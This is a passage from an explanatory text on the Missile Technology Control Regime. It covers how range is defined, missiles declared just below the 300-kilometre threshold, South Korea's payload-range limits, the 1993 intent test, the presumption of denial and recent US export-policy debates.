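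France and Britain went ahead with the sale. In 2002 the partners agreed on the definition of range that the Annex still uses, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the Black Shaheen was the reason. The definition requires assuming "the most fuel-efficient flight profile", so if a cruise missile flies further at higher altitude, its range cannot be calculated at sea level.

The partners weakened the new definition of range as they adopted it. Gormley and Speier report that the regime also issued a statement making the exporting government solely responsible for determining range. Each partner could therefore calculate the range of its own exports, and no one else had the authority to correct the result.

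GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that partners still disagreed over whether particular cruise missiles could be modified to fly further. The same problem had arisen with Christopher's broader definition, and it now divided the regime's own members. The State Department was more hopeful, telling the auditors that the definitions had caused trouble in the past but that the new ones would help partners resolve technical questions.

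Arms Control Wonk thought that events had gone against the State Department. It concluded from trade-press reports that Britain had agreed in about 2009 to sell Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, with little sign of protest from Washington. Neither government had confirmed the sale when the post appeared in 2011. Even if the sale went ahead, it would not prove that Britain measured the missile wrongly, because a partner can accept that a missile is in Category I and still approve the export as a rare exception.

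A common threshold cannot keep competition fair if exporters measure payload and range differently. According to the same post, the rules prevented the American company Lockheed Martin from selling its own comparable missile while European competitors ignored them.

### Missiles built just under the line

Several export missiles have declared ranges slightly below 300 kilometres. Russia advertises the Iskander-E ballistic missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. China's CX-1 cruise missile also has a declared range of 280 kilometres. Russia and India declared a range of 290 kilometres for the early BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile they developed together. These figures are so similar that the makers probably had the threshold in mind.

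This breaks no rule if the figures describe what the missiles can really do. A maker that builds the smaller rocket from the worked example because it is easier to export has complied with the regime, and the partners should welcome that choice because the buyer gets a less capable missile. A maker that builds the larger rocket and describes it only by its 276-kilometre range has misdeclared it, even though the figure is accurate. A catalogue could list both rockets as missiles with a range of less than 300 kilometres.

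On its declared figures, the Iskander-E is below the Category I threshold, because it would fly slightly less than 280 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. With a much lighter warhead it might pass 300 kilometres, which would put it in Category II under Item 19. The catalogue doesn't show whether 280 kilometres is the design's maximum range when fully fuelled or a lower figure that the seller chose to declare.

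Gormley and Speier put the BrahMos's payload at 200 kilograms, so the missile belongs in Category I only if it could carry far more than its usual warhead. For this missile, the 300-kilometre threshold mainly determines whether Item 19 controls the complete system on the basis of range. GAO reported that partners, which did not yet include India, nevertheless questioned Russia's help with the project and asked for more discussion of what the missile could do.

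Colonel-General Anatoly Mazurkevich, who ran international cooperation at the Russian defence ministry, said Moscow was "not keen" to see the BrahMos missile go to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range. Arms Control Wonk, which quotes him, calls the missile compliant with the regime and easy to modify. Since joining the regime, India has tested longer-range versions.

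A missile can therefore genuinely meet the limit and still be easy for its buyer to modify to exceed it. How easy depends on why the range is low. If the engine and airframe are small, the buyer has to design a new missile. If the maker has left space empty or added a software limit, much less work may be enough. The regime's definition of range covers some of these cases, because it assumes full tanks and ignores operating limits. It does not cover later changes to the design, so their treatment depends largely on how officials understand "inherent capability".

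### South Korea's sliding limit

South Korea and the United States spent more than forty years adjusting a bilateral limit on the payload and range of the ballistic missiles that South Korea built for its own forces. The limit was separate from the MTCR, and it gives an example of two governments writing the trade-off between payload and range into a rule.

The arrangement began in 1979 with limits of 180 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload. Janes and CSIS's *South Korea Looking at Heavier Missile Payloads* (2017) both report that South Korea accepted these limits in return for American help with missile technology. CSIS calls the arrangement a memorandum of agreement, but Park and Hong's *Korean Ballistic Missile Range Extended to 800-km* (2012) describes the guidelines as a voluntary statement of South Korean policy that did not legally need American consent.

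In 2001, as South Korea joined the MTCR, its missile range limit rose to 300 kilometres, still with a 500-kilogram payload. In return, the United States had insisted on a right to inspect missile factories, information at each stage from research to deployment, and disclosure of civilian rocket research, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Inspectors with that access could check a missile's inherent capability directly. MTCR partners have no such right to check each other's exports.

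Park and Hong report that a separate rule for cruise missiles let South Korea build them with any range if the warhead weighed 500 kilograms or less, and with a warhead of any weight if the range was 300 kilometres or less. Like the Category I threshold, the rule therefore covered only missiles above both figures. But if officials looked only at the declared payload and range, South Korea could build a cruise missile that carried 450 kilograms for 1,500 kilometres. Such a missile could probably carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres if it carried less fuel, which would put it in Category I if it were exported.

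The 2012 revision added an explicit trade-off between payload and range for ballistic missiles. South Korea told the United States about the change on 5 October and announced it two days later. Missiles could now carry 500 kilograms up to 800 kilometres, or a heavier payload over a shorter distance. Arms Control Wonk's *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (2012) lists 1,000 kilograms for 550 kilometres as one permitted combination, and Park and Hong list 1,500 kilograms for 300 kilometres as another.

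NTI describes the clause as letting payload rise in inverse proportion to range, but the published limits are looser. Under strict inverse proportion, doubling the payload to 1,000 kilograms would have halved the range to 400 kilometres, whereas the rule allowed 550. The looser limit is closer to how rockets behave, because the payload is only part of the mass that the engine has to move. Doubling the payload of the larger rocket in the worked example from 500 to 1,000 kilograms reduces its range by about two-fifths, from 381 to 225 kilometres.

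The clause let South Korea exchange range for a heavier warhead, but it did not let South Korea exceed 800 kilometres with a lighter one. Arms Control Wonk pointed out, however, that a missile built to carry 500 kilograms for 800 kilometres could probably reach Beijing or Tokyo with 400 kilograms. The limit governed what South Korea declared and deployed rather than what its missiles could do, so its neighbours had to decide whether it reassured them.

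The two governments removed the payload limit in 2017, after a series of North Korean missile tests, and kept the 800-kilometre range limit. This also removed much of the range limit's effect, because a missile powerful enough to carry a heavy warhead 800 kilometres can carry a lighter one further. In 2020 South Korea began testing the Hyunmoo-4, which has a declared range of 800 kilometres and a reported payload of about 2,000 kilograms. With half that load it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020). It complied with the guidelines because its heavy warhead kept its range to 800 kilometres.

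The Carnegie Endowment explains that the earlier guidelines assumed governments could control a missile by limiting either its payload or its range, as long as the other stayed fixed. But a designer can meet a range limit with no stated payload by making the warhead heavy enough. Any threshold that limits only one of two quantities that can be traded for each other would have the same weakness, including a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model.

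In July 2020 the two governments also lifted their restrictions on solid-fuel space rockets, which South Korea wanted for launching surveillance satellites. They abolished the guidelines on 21 May 2021. South Korea could then build ballistic missiles of any size for its own forces, but as an MTCR partner it still had to apply a presumption against exporting any that fell in Category I.

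## What did the 1993 revision add?

On 7 January 1993 the MTCR's partners, by then 22 governments, replaced the Guidelines of 1987. They kept the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold and added a second test, of the buyer's intent. If a government judges that the buyer intends to use a missile to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it must presume against the sale, however small the missile is.

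### From the Gulf War to a new text

Even before the Gulf War, some governments wanted controls on more than nuclear delivery. Ozga records that when Australia joined in July 1990, weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, its ministers said they wanted to restrain many kinds of missile, whatever warhead they carried. The war made this more urgent. Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia for several weeks, and Voice of America's *Missile Technology Controls Strengthened* (1993), an editorial giving the American government's view, said the death toll would have been devastating if the missiles had carried chemical or biological warheads.

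The Scud was already above the Category I threshold, and Iraq had bought its Scuds from the Soviet Union, which was outside the regime, so the Scud did not reveal a gap in the threshold. Governments were alarmed by the combination of missiles and the chemical weapons that Iraq had used on its own citizens. The White House (1991) cited both on 7 March 1991, when it extended American export controls over goods and assistance that could help missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

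Later that month, at a meeting in Tokyo, Canada suggested amending the Annex to reflect the payloads and distances needed to deliver chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors had not yet started work in Iraq, so their discovery of Iraqi chemical and biological warheads, which Spector says led to the 1993 change, can only have strengthened a case Canada had already made.

Canada's suggestion implied lower limits. Ozga reports that at their November 1991 plenary the partners rejected lower range thresholds and instead discussed covering all weapons of mass destruction, and that some members thought the existing rules were already too restrictive. Technical experts met in Rome in April 1992 and drafted what became the intent test, a set of criteria for telling whether an import was meant for peaceful use or for a weapons programme. The partners approved the wider scope in Oslo that July.

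Lower numbers would have worked badly because chemical and biological weapons have no minimum weight comparable to that of a nuclear weapon, which needs a critical mass of material. A smaller quantity of a chemical or biological agent may do less harm, but a missile with even a very small payload could still deliver it. Richard Boucher, the State Department spokesman who announced the revision, said that virtually every rocket or drone could carry some type of weapon of mass destruction (Dybvik 1993, *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles*). A payload limit low enough to cover all of them would also have covered the ordinary battlefield missiles that partners regularly sold.

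### The two texts compared

The US Government published its version of the Guidelines in 1987 and a revised version in 1993. Each has seven numbered paragraphs after a short preamble.

| Clause | 1987 | January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Applies to technology for missiles whose payload and range exceed "stated parameters" | Applies to technology "related to missiles" |
| 1: purpose | Limit the spread of nuclear weapons | Limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
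| 1: scope | Technology for missiles above the stated parameters | The same, plus every delivery system, except crewed aircraft, that can deliver WMD |
| 1: space programmes | No wish to impede them if they could not contribute to nuclear delivery | No wish to impede them if they could not contribute to WMD delivery |
| 2: Category I | Strong presumption to deny | The same, "regardless of their purpose" |
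| 2: intent | No provision | Strong presumption to deny any Annex item, or any missile, that the government judges is intended for WMD delivery |
| 3: factors to weigh | Five, two of them about nuclear weapons | The same five, with WMD in place of nuclear weapons |
| 4: design and production technology | As much scrutiny as the equipment | Unchanged |
| 5: assurances from the buyer's government | Required if the export could contribute to nuclear delivery | Required if it could contribute to WMD delivery |
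| 6 and 7: sharing information; inviting other states to adhere | Included | Unchanged |

Most of the edits replace "nuclear" with "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD). If almost any missile can carry a chemical weapon, almost any Annex item that helps someone build a missile could contribute to WMD delivery. Read literally, paragraph 5 now requires assurances for nearly all such exports. The change also narrowed the promise to space programmes, since a rocket too small for a nuclear warhead might still deliver a chemical one.

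The words "regardless of their purpose" are relevant to an earlier dispute between partners. In 1989 France planned to supply Brazil with its Viking rocket engine technology, and a French spokesman said the rules permitted this if safeguards kept the use peaceful. American officials answered that Brazil could use the technology for ballistic missiles and had a history of developing military rockets from its civilian programme. Under the 1993 wording, a peaceful purpose does not remove the presumption of denial for a Category I item, although a government may still weigh that purpose when considering a rare exception.

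The intent test covers every item in the Annex, in either category, and complete missiles "whether or not in the Annex". It does not cover an unlisted component, such as an ordinary industrial valve, even if the buyer wants it for a chemical missile. The catch-all controls of 2003 dealt with such parts. The MTCR's current Guidelines keep the intent test word for word and add one factor for officials to weigh, the risk that terrorists could obtain the goods.

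Paragraph 2 uses the same phrase, a strong presumption to deny, for both tests. The Guidelines set conditions for an exception only for Category I, where the buyer's government must give binding undertakings and the supplier must take responsibility for the end use. They set no equivalent conditions for selling a smaller missile that the supplier believes is meant to deliver WMD.

### The threshold did not move

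The 1993 revision left the 500-kilogram figure in Category I unchanged. Ozga records that the January revision changed neither the payload and range limits nor the Annex, and the US Government's copy of the Annex from June 1996 still has both original figures in Item 1. The revision is easily misread as having lowered the figure because Boucher spoke of missiles "regardless of their payload or range", and the partners added smaller missiles to the Annex a few months later.

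In January 1993, the British minister Douglas Hogg likewise told Parliament that the regime now covered delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons, and he mentioned no new figures (Hansard, 1993).

If the partners had cut the Category I payload threshold to 200 kilograms, a presumption of denial would have applied to every sale of a cruise missile able to carry that much for 1,000 kilometres. Under the revision they adopted, the presumption applies only when the seller judges that the buyer wants the missile for WMD delivery.

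### Item 19

The partners extended the Annex to lighter missiles but put them in Category II. Item 19, for complete rockets and drones outside Item 1, sets a minimum range of 300 kilometres but no minimum payload, so officials have to consider the furthest a vehicle could fly with a light load. On payload and range alone, the smaller rocket in the worked example belongs in Item 19.

The partners approved Item 19 in November 1991, before the intent test, but did not put it into effect then. In March 1993, in Canberra, they approved Item 20, which covers subsystems for Item 19 vehicles, and they implemented both items on 1 July 1993, according to Ozga. Item 19 therefore belongs to the same reform as the January Guidelines but took effect six months later.

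Reporting at the time was confused about the new item's scope. After the Canberra meeting, *23 Countries Move Further to Control Missile Exports* (Odessey 1993) reported that partners expected to add systems with ranges of up to 300 kilometres, but the item covers ranges of 300 kilometres and above. Complete missiles with shorter ranges stayed off the list, so only the intent test applied to them. An American official told Odessey that the technical standards had to be strict enough to control weapons of mass destruction without interfering with legitimate trade.

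*Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter in an early edition of the American handbook, says the regime controls these vehicles because they suit chemical and biological weapons. They are much like Item 1 systems except in size. The chapter lists 23 countries with companies that produce them, and 12 of those countries are not among the 29 partners named in the handbook's *Introduction* as of June 1998. With so many producers outside the regime, a near-ban would have cost the partners sales without denying buyers the missiles. This may help explain why the partners settled for case-by-case review.

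### Four combinations of capability and intent

Together, the two tests produce four cases for a complete missile.

| | Seller does not judge that the missile is for WMD delivery | Seller judges that it is |
|---|---|---|
| **At or above 500 kg and 300 km** | Strong presumption to deny | Strong presumption to deny, on both grounds |
| **Below either figure** | Case-by-case review if the missile is on the Annex; otherwise the seller's ordinary arms-export rules | Strong presumption to deny, even if the missile is not on the Annex |

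A small-satellite launcher that could also carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres falls in Category I. A request from a university that wants it for research faces the same presumption of denial as a request from an army. Evidence that the army plans to fit it with chemical warheads barely changes the rule, though it removes most of the case for a rare exception.

The outcome for the 200-kilogram cruise missile depends on how the buyer plans to use it. A navy that wants it for use against ships gets a case-by-case review under Item 19. If the supplier has persuasive evidence that another buyer plans to arm it with a biological weapon, the presumption of denial is as strong as for the satellite launcher. The test even covers an unlisted artillery rocket with a range of only 80 kilometres.

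The revision made the most difference in the bottom right-hand cell. Under the 1987 Guidelines, a partner could have sold that cruise missile to a country with a chemical weapons programme without breaking any rule about complete missiles, because the missile was not on the list and chemical delivery was outside the regime's purpose.

### What counts as evidence, and who decides

A government must judge intent from "all available, persuasive information", using factors that include the five in paragraph 3. These cover the buyer's missile and space programmes, the stated end use and any assurances, and how much the export would help with WMD delivery. The Guidelines do not define "persuasive" or specify how likely the forbidden use has to be.

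Contemporary accounts described the standard in different ways. The text applies when a government judges that missiles "are intended" to deliver weapons of mass destruction. According to Dybvik, Boucher said it would be enough that a missile "might be intended" for that use. Odessey wrote that the presumption applied if the exporter suspected such a use. Ozga described a restriction on selling any missile to a country thought to be developing such weapons, which would make the missile's purpose irrelevant.

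These readings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a country with a suspected chemical weapons programme orders short-range rockets for its army, and nothing links the rockets to that programme. A supplier following Ozga's description would refuse the sale, but one following the text could approve it, because it has no persuasive evidence about these rockets. The negotiations give some support to the narrower reading. In Oslo the United States asked partners to control all exports to countries "known" to have suspicious missile projects. The partners reportedly supported the idea but did not write it into the Guidelines.

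Under the Guidelines, the decision to transfer is the exporting government's "sole and sovereign" judgement, and it must exchange information with other partners only "as necessary and appropriate". This is awkward because the best evidence of a buyer's plans often comes from spies or intercepted messages. A government that holds such evidence may give only a vague warning to protect its source, and an exporting government that could lose a contract has a reason to doubt it. James LeMunyon, a former American export official, told Odessey that Washington wanted to know whether other partners would decide the same application in the same way. He thought better coordination was the regime's biggest challenge.

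### Closing a gap or restoring discretion?

The main argument for the intent test is that chemical and biological weapons weigh too little for any payload limit to separate the worrying missiles from the rest, so a government has to look at the buyer. In *Controlling Missile Proliferation*, a speech to the Canberra plenary, Australia's foreign minister Evans (1993) called the wider coverage an important step forward. The test also gives buyers less reason to order missiles just below the threshold, and it allows ordinary defence sales.

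Critics can reply that the test brings back the discretion the numbers were meant to limit. Speier argued that exact figures let governments coordinate around a clear engineering definition. Other partners can point to the threshold when one of them sells a missile that carries 600 kilograms for 400 kilometres. But if it sells a missile that carries only 200 kilograms to a suspect buyer, they have to argue about that buyer's plans, perhaps with evidence they cannot show.

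This objection is right about enforcement but overstates what the partners gave up. Before 1993 they had full discretion over complete missiles below the threshold, so even a vague presumption added a restraint. The test can only add a reason to refuse, so a government cannot use a buyer's good intentions to take a large missile out of Category I. Applying the numbers also required judgement, as the dispute over the Black Shaheen's range later showed.

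Outsiders seem to have found the figures easier to accept than the intent test. Four days after the revision, President Boris Yeltsin ordered controls on Russian missile exports that used the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures. Ozga notes that China refused to adopt the 1993 changes, and that some partners therefore did not count it as an adherent. But China accepted the two figures in its 1994 statement with the United States. Its refusal may have had little to do with the intent test, given its quarrel with Washington over Taiwan.

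The test would have had a very different effect if it had replaced the capability threshold. According to a trade-press report that Ozga summarises, the State Department wanted in August 1993 to turn the regime into an "intent-based agreement" resembling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several senators objected that new members could then export ballistic missile technology by calling it technology for peaceful space launchers.

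## How strong is the "strong presumption of denial"?

Each supplier decides how strong the presumption is, and the decision has depended mostly on who is buying. The United States has supplied Britain with nuclear missiles throughout the regime's existence, but for decades it refused to sell space rockets to most of the countries that joined the regime later. Since 2025 it has been willing to make exceptions for a wider group of friendly countries.

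### What a government must do before it approves an export

Paragraph 2 of the Guidelines bans transfers of Category I production facilities "until further notice". It lets a government approve anything else in the category, such as a complete missile, a guidance set or the drawings for an engine, "only on rare occasions" and on two conditions:

1. The buyer's government gives binding undertakings. It promises to use the item only for the stated purpose, not to modify or copy it without the supplier's consent, and not to pass on the item, any copy or anything derived from it.
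2. The supplier's government takes responsibility for "all steps necessary" to make sure that the buyer keeps to the stated purpose.

The second condition requires the supplier to check how the buyer uses the missiles. A promise is hard to enforce once a missile is abroad, so a supplier that took the condition seriously would have to keep counting missiles and inspecting storage sites for as long as the buyer had them. But the Guidelines do not list the steps a supplier must take, and the regime has no way to check that the supplier has taken them.

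Each supplier government makes its own decision, so partners do not vote on exceptions. The Guidelines also leave "rare" undefined, so a hundred missiles under one contract could count as one occasion or as a hundred. The MTCR calls the presumption "unconditional", meaning only that it applies whatever the purpose of the export. A government that obtains the undertakings and accepts responsibility can approve any Category I export except a production facility. Other partners can complain that it does so too often, but they have not agreed on a numerical limit.

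### Why factories are treated most strictly

According to CSIS, the ban exists because transferring production facilities helps to create new suppliers. A country that buys finished missiles depends on the seller for spare parts and replacements, while one that buys the factory can replace what it fires, build more and sell the surplus. The factory buyer's promise not to pass on copies would still formally apply, but the original seller would have lost most of its leverage. If the new producer were outside the regime, it would also have made no commitment to refuse its own customers.

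The ban covers only production facilities. The technology for making a missile falls under the ordinary presumption of denial, like the rest of Category I. On a rare occasion, a supplier could therefore license the drawings and train the engineers while still refusing to supply the plant. The words "until further notice" also mean that the partners could lift the ban, though they would presumably need a consensus.

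### Licensing, consultation and sanctions

Only national law binds exporters. In the United States, the State Department licenses most complete missiles and the Commerce Department licenses equipment with civil uses. *Missile Technology FAQs*, guidance for exporters that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote before 2013, advises applicants whose goods will go into a missile project to always give the missile's maximum range and payload.

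National law can be stricter than the Guidelines. Before most missile-related items can go to China, the US Commerce Secretary must certify to Congress that the export will not harm the American space-launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities. A legislature can also loosen its country's controls, and the other partners have no legal means to stop it.

Partners also have a "no-undercut" policy, under which a government must consult the partner that refused an export but may then approve the sale. Writers often overstate this policy, as CSIS does when it describes an agreement that if one partner denies an export, all the others will too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the duty to consult applies to the same or similar items going to the same end user, so it does not cover a different buyer in the same country. It also does not cover refusals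 under catch-all controls, although many governments take those into account anyway.

The policy also takes effect only after a government has denied a licence. If a company never applies because it expects to fail, its government has no denial to report, and a competitor in another country can sell without consulting anyone.

American sanctions law provides the heaviest penalties, and they are mostly aimed at companies outside the regime. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, which Congress enacted in November 1990, the president must punish a foreign company or person who knowingly trades in Annex items that contribute to missiles in a country that does not adhere to the regime. The penalty depends on the category:

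| What the company transferred | What it loses | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A Category II item | US government contracts for missile equipment or technology, and licences to receive such goods | Two years |
| A Category I item | All US government contracts, and licences for everything on the US Munitions List, which covers military goods in general | At least two years |
| Either, if it substantially helped the missile programme | The right to sell its products in the United States, in addition to the above | At least two years |

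In the M-11 dispute, the category determined the penalty. The United States twice imposed sanctions over China's missile trade with Pakistan, both times for Category II parts, so the law required only a two-year ban on missile-related contracts and licences. If the Clinton administration had concluded that China shipped complete missiles, the law would have required it to cut the same firms off from all American military exports.

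The president can waive the sanctions by finding that a waiver is essential to national security and giving Congress 45 working days' notice. A larger exemption, with a narrow exception, covers exports that an adherent country has authorised under its own laws and exports whose end user is in an adherent country. In this statute, "adherent" includes the regime's own members. France and Britain approved the Black Shaheen sale themselves, so the United States could not have used this law against the missile's makers even if it was right about the range.

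The law therefore deters Chinese and North Korean companies, and European companies that export without a licence. It does almost nothing to stop a partner government from making an exception, and the other partners can only argue with that government.

### Exports that went ahead

The clearest example of an approved transfer is the Trident II, the submarine-launched ballistic missile that carries Britain's nuclear warheads. It far exceeds the Category I threshold, and because it is meant to deliver nuclear weapons, the presumption of denial should apply under the 1993 intent test as well. The Guidelines contain no exemption for established nuclear powers.

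The United States supplies Britain with missiles under an agreement older than the regime. President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed on the sale of Polaris missiles at Nassau in December 1962, according to the U.S. Navy, and the two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement the following April. On 19 October 1982 they extended it to Trident II in an exchange of notes, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Acquisition by the United Kingdom of the Trident II Weapon System* (1983). The regime's founders accepted existing arrangements of this kind. Britain leases its missiles from the American stockpile and, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer*, also imports the re-entry vehicles, which are Category I subsystems in their own right.

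American licensing rules make an exception for the same allies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters need a licence to supply even unlisted goods for missiles that deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. The exception covers the government nuclear programmes of NATO members that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Apart from the United States, these are Britain and France.

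Other approvals had different justifications. The United States has for years licensed exports of the Tomahawk, a Category I cruise missile, for projects with Britain and Australia. Van Diepen argues in *Missile Technology Decontrol Proposals Are Counterproductive* that both countries' records on export control and non-proliferation give Washington a clear basis for overcoming the presumption. These approvals come closest to how the Guidelines are meant to work, where a supplier assesses a particular buyer and approves a particular sale.

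Israel, which is not a partner, received American help with the Arrow, a ballistic missile interceptor. An interceptor can fall into Category I because a buyer might turn its booster into an offensive missile. Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, says the United States made an exception for the joint programme, with safeguards, because the programme predated the regime. According to CSIS, however, the State Department opposed exports of the finished Arrow 3 to other countries for years before Germany was able to buy it.

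The cases for Trident and Arrow both rest on commitments made before 1987. A government can cite such a commitment without suggesting that it would make the same one today, and there can be no more of them. The Tomahawk exports rest on a judgement about the buyer, so a supplier can justify similar exports to any country it trusts.

### The United States widens its exceptions

From September 1993 until January 2025, stated American policy was stricter than the Guidelines. According to Van Diepen, it prohibited all Category I exports to countries outside the regime. The United States also would not encourage a partner's own military missile programme unless it had supported that programme before 1987, which in practice limited its help to the British and French strategic forces.

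Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, complain that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial. Wilson had recently directed international space policy at the White House, and many of his examples are space rockets. The Tomahawk licences show that the complaint is overstated for Britain and Australia. The presumption was fairly weak for a few old customers like them, but close to absolute for nearly everyone else.

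President Biden replaced the 1993 policy on 3 January 2025 with a National Security Memorandum. The government has not published the text, so the main evidence is a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). It announces "increased flexibility" for exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to "certain partners with strong export control systems". "Partners" means friendly countries, whether or not they belong to the regime. The table compares the two policies on military exports, using the fact sheet and Van Diepen's reading of it.

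| American export | Policy from September 1993 | Policy from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category I missiles and drones for countries outside the regime | Prohibited | Apparently possible for selected countries |
| Help with an MTCR partner's own Category I military missiles | Generally only for programmes supported before 1987 | Possible for selected countries |
| Help with the Category I military missiles of a country outside the regime | Generally refused | Unchanged |
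| Production facilities | Prohibited | "Complete" facilities excluded |

The last row may hide a change. The fact sheet rules out "complete production facilities" that contain everything needed to make a Category I system independently, while the Guidelines prohibit Category I production facilities without that qualification. A plant that assembled cruise missiles from imported American engines could not produce them independently, so it might be allowed under the fact sheet but prohibited under the Guidelines. Van Diepen reads the memorandum as reaffirming the full ban, and the fact sheet also promises consistency with the Guidelines. Without the memorandum's text, nobody outside government can be sure which reading is right.

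Officials had in mind a problem with AUKUS, the security partnership through which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share nuclear-powered submarines and develop advanced weapons. A former official told Breaking Defense (*New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales*, 2025) that AUKUS had been "a special pain point", because Washington was cooperating on submarines armed with conventional missiles while refusing to sell rocket stages. A spokesperson for the National Security Council said the memorandum "wholly overhauls and replaces" the old policy.

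The memorandum's practical effect is harder to establish. Wilson and Swope noted in March 2025 that the government had not named the eligible countries, though its statements pointed to Australia, Britain and probably India. Six months later, CSIS could not tell whether officials had applied the memorandum meaningfully. The Trump administration seems to have kept it. When the administration loosened the rules for drones in September 2025, it said the change "complements" the Biden policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

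### Proposals to exempt allies

The memorandum left the presumption in place and widened the exceptions, but some members of Congress want to remove the presumption for allies. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3068* (2025), introduced that April, would end any "presumption of denial" for exports to NATO members, "major non-NATO allies" (a legal status the United States gives selected friendly countries), and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Shetty's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (2025) reports that the bill would also let the government exempt Category I rockets and drones from licensing through binding bilateral agreements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 26 votes to 24 on 22 July 2025. By June 2026 it had gone no further, according to *H.R. 3068 (119th) Bill Overview*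 on PolicySoup, a legislation-tracking site.

The bill is loosely drafted in two places. It covers both categories, but the Guidelines apply a presumption of denial to Category II items only when the supplier judges that the buyer wants them for WMD delivery. Read literally, the bill would waive the Category II presumption in that case. The major non-NATO allies also included Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the regime, when the sponsors introduced the bill. Four months earlier, the deputy national security adviser, Jon Finer, had warned that the long-range missiles Pakistan was developing could eventually reach the United States.

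The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a more selective proposal in July 2026. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, Embree and Fein (2026) propose sorting allies into a three-tier "TRUST bubble", modelled on levels of security clearance. A country's tier would depend on its export controls, security vetting, cyber defences, defence spending, alliance with the United States and contribution to American arms production. Washington could disqualify a country whose trade with China gave Beijing real leverage, and could withdraw the privileges at any time. Embree and Fein would also end the automatic exclusion of missile technology from AUKUS trade, and they want Congress to remove most of the regime's limits from American law.

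The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) states that further reforms to how the United States implements the regime "may be appropriate", so that close allies can contribute more "while still maintaining adequate protections". It does not name the reforms or the allies.

### Should allies get a presumption of approval?

Tom Karako's CSIS paper makes the fullest case for reversing the rule. He would replace the strong presumption of denial with a "strong presumption for approval" for certain close allies, including for help with production, such as American assistance to Japan and Australia in building Tomahawks or hypersonic missiles. He would keep the no-undercut policy and the Annex, which would serve as a list of what to withhold from hostile countries. If the regime cannot accommodate these changes, he would abandon it.

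Karako argues that a long-range missile programme used to be good evidence of nuclear ambitions, because early guidance was so inaccurate that such missiles made little military sense without nuclear warheads. Guidance is now precise, and many armies want long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Meanwhile Iran and North Korea, which the regime was supposed to hold back, have become suppliers to Russia. He argues that now, denying missiles to allies weakens the countries that the United States expects to help deter Russia and China.

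He also argues that arming allies would prevent nuclear proliferation, because allies that can defend themselves with conventional missiles have less reason to want nuclear ones. Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, suggested in 2022 that Japan might consider sharing American nuclear weapons, and South Korean polls show similar interest. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* also presents looser controls as a way to prevent new nuclear states.

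This is the weaker part of the case. The remarks and the polls show that some people in both countries are interested in nuclear weapons, but they don't show that conventional missiles would satisfy them. An ally that later decided to acquire nuclear weapons would already own a suitable delivery system, and the 500-kilogram threshold was meant to prevent that combination of warhead and missile.

Van Diepen's main objection is that if the United States uses its national discretion to arm its friends, it sets a precedent for other suppliers to use theirs to arm countries hostile to the United States, perhaps by describing the exports as space technology. He objects more strongly to exemptions that remove the licence altogether, because partners have committed to considering every transfer, "to any destination", case by case. Although the memorandum can be defended as a generous reading of "rare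 occasions", a standing presumption of approval cannot, because it reverses the text's presumption of denial.

Supporters of reform can answer that Russia's exports don't depend on an American precedent. Wilson and Swope, who call Russia a "very notional" member of the regime, quote a US Secretary of State's warning that Moscow intended to share advanced space and satellite technology with North Korea. A US refusal to sell to Australia is unlikely to change that intention.

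That answer works for Russia but not for undecided governments. Van Diepen points out that the United States relies on the Guidelines when it asks other countries to stop a suspicious shipment. Those countries can refuse more easily if Washington treats the same rules as optional for its own customers. Trident never caused quite this problem because few suppliers could point to a missile agreement from 1963, whereas almost any supplier can say that its customer is a trusted friend with good export controls.

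Factories are the hardest case. If the ban exists to prevent new suppliers, it matters less when the buyer is Japan or Australia, since both are partners and would have to apply the presumption to their own exports. It matters more for countries outside the regime. Wilson and Swope's candidates for favourable treatment include two of these, Israel and Taiwan, and possibly Ukraine, which is a partner. An exception limited to partners would be easier to defend, but it would conflict with the regime's principle that membership entitles nobody to another member's technology. It would also encourage countries to join to obtain missile factories.

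## Why are space rockets and large drones treated as missiles?

Satellite launchers and large surveillance drones fall under Category I because they can meet its payload and range threshold, as missiles can. The founding governments restricted space rockets from the start, despite the burden on civilian customers, because a country that can build a satellite launcher has solved most of the problems of building a long-range missile. The reasons for including drones were weaker. The partners have not agreed to change the rule for drones, but the United States has loosened it on its own since 2020.

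### What a launcher and a missile have in common

A satellite launcher and a long-range ballistic missile both fire several stages in sequence to push a payload out of the atmosphere at great speed. *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (Brockmann and Raju, 2022) notes that both can use the same engines, propellants, airframes, flight systems and stage-separation mechanisms. The Soviet Union and the United States developed the launchers of their first satellites from ballistic missiles.

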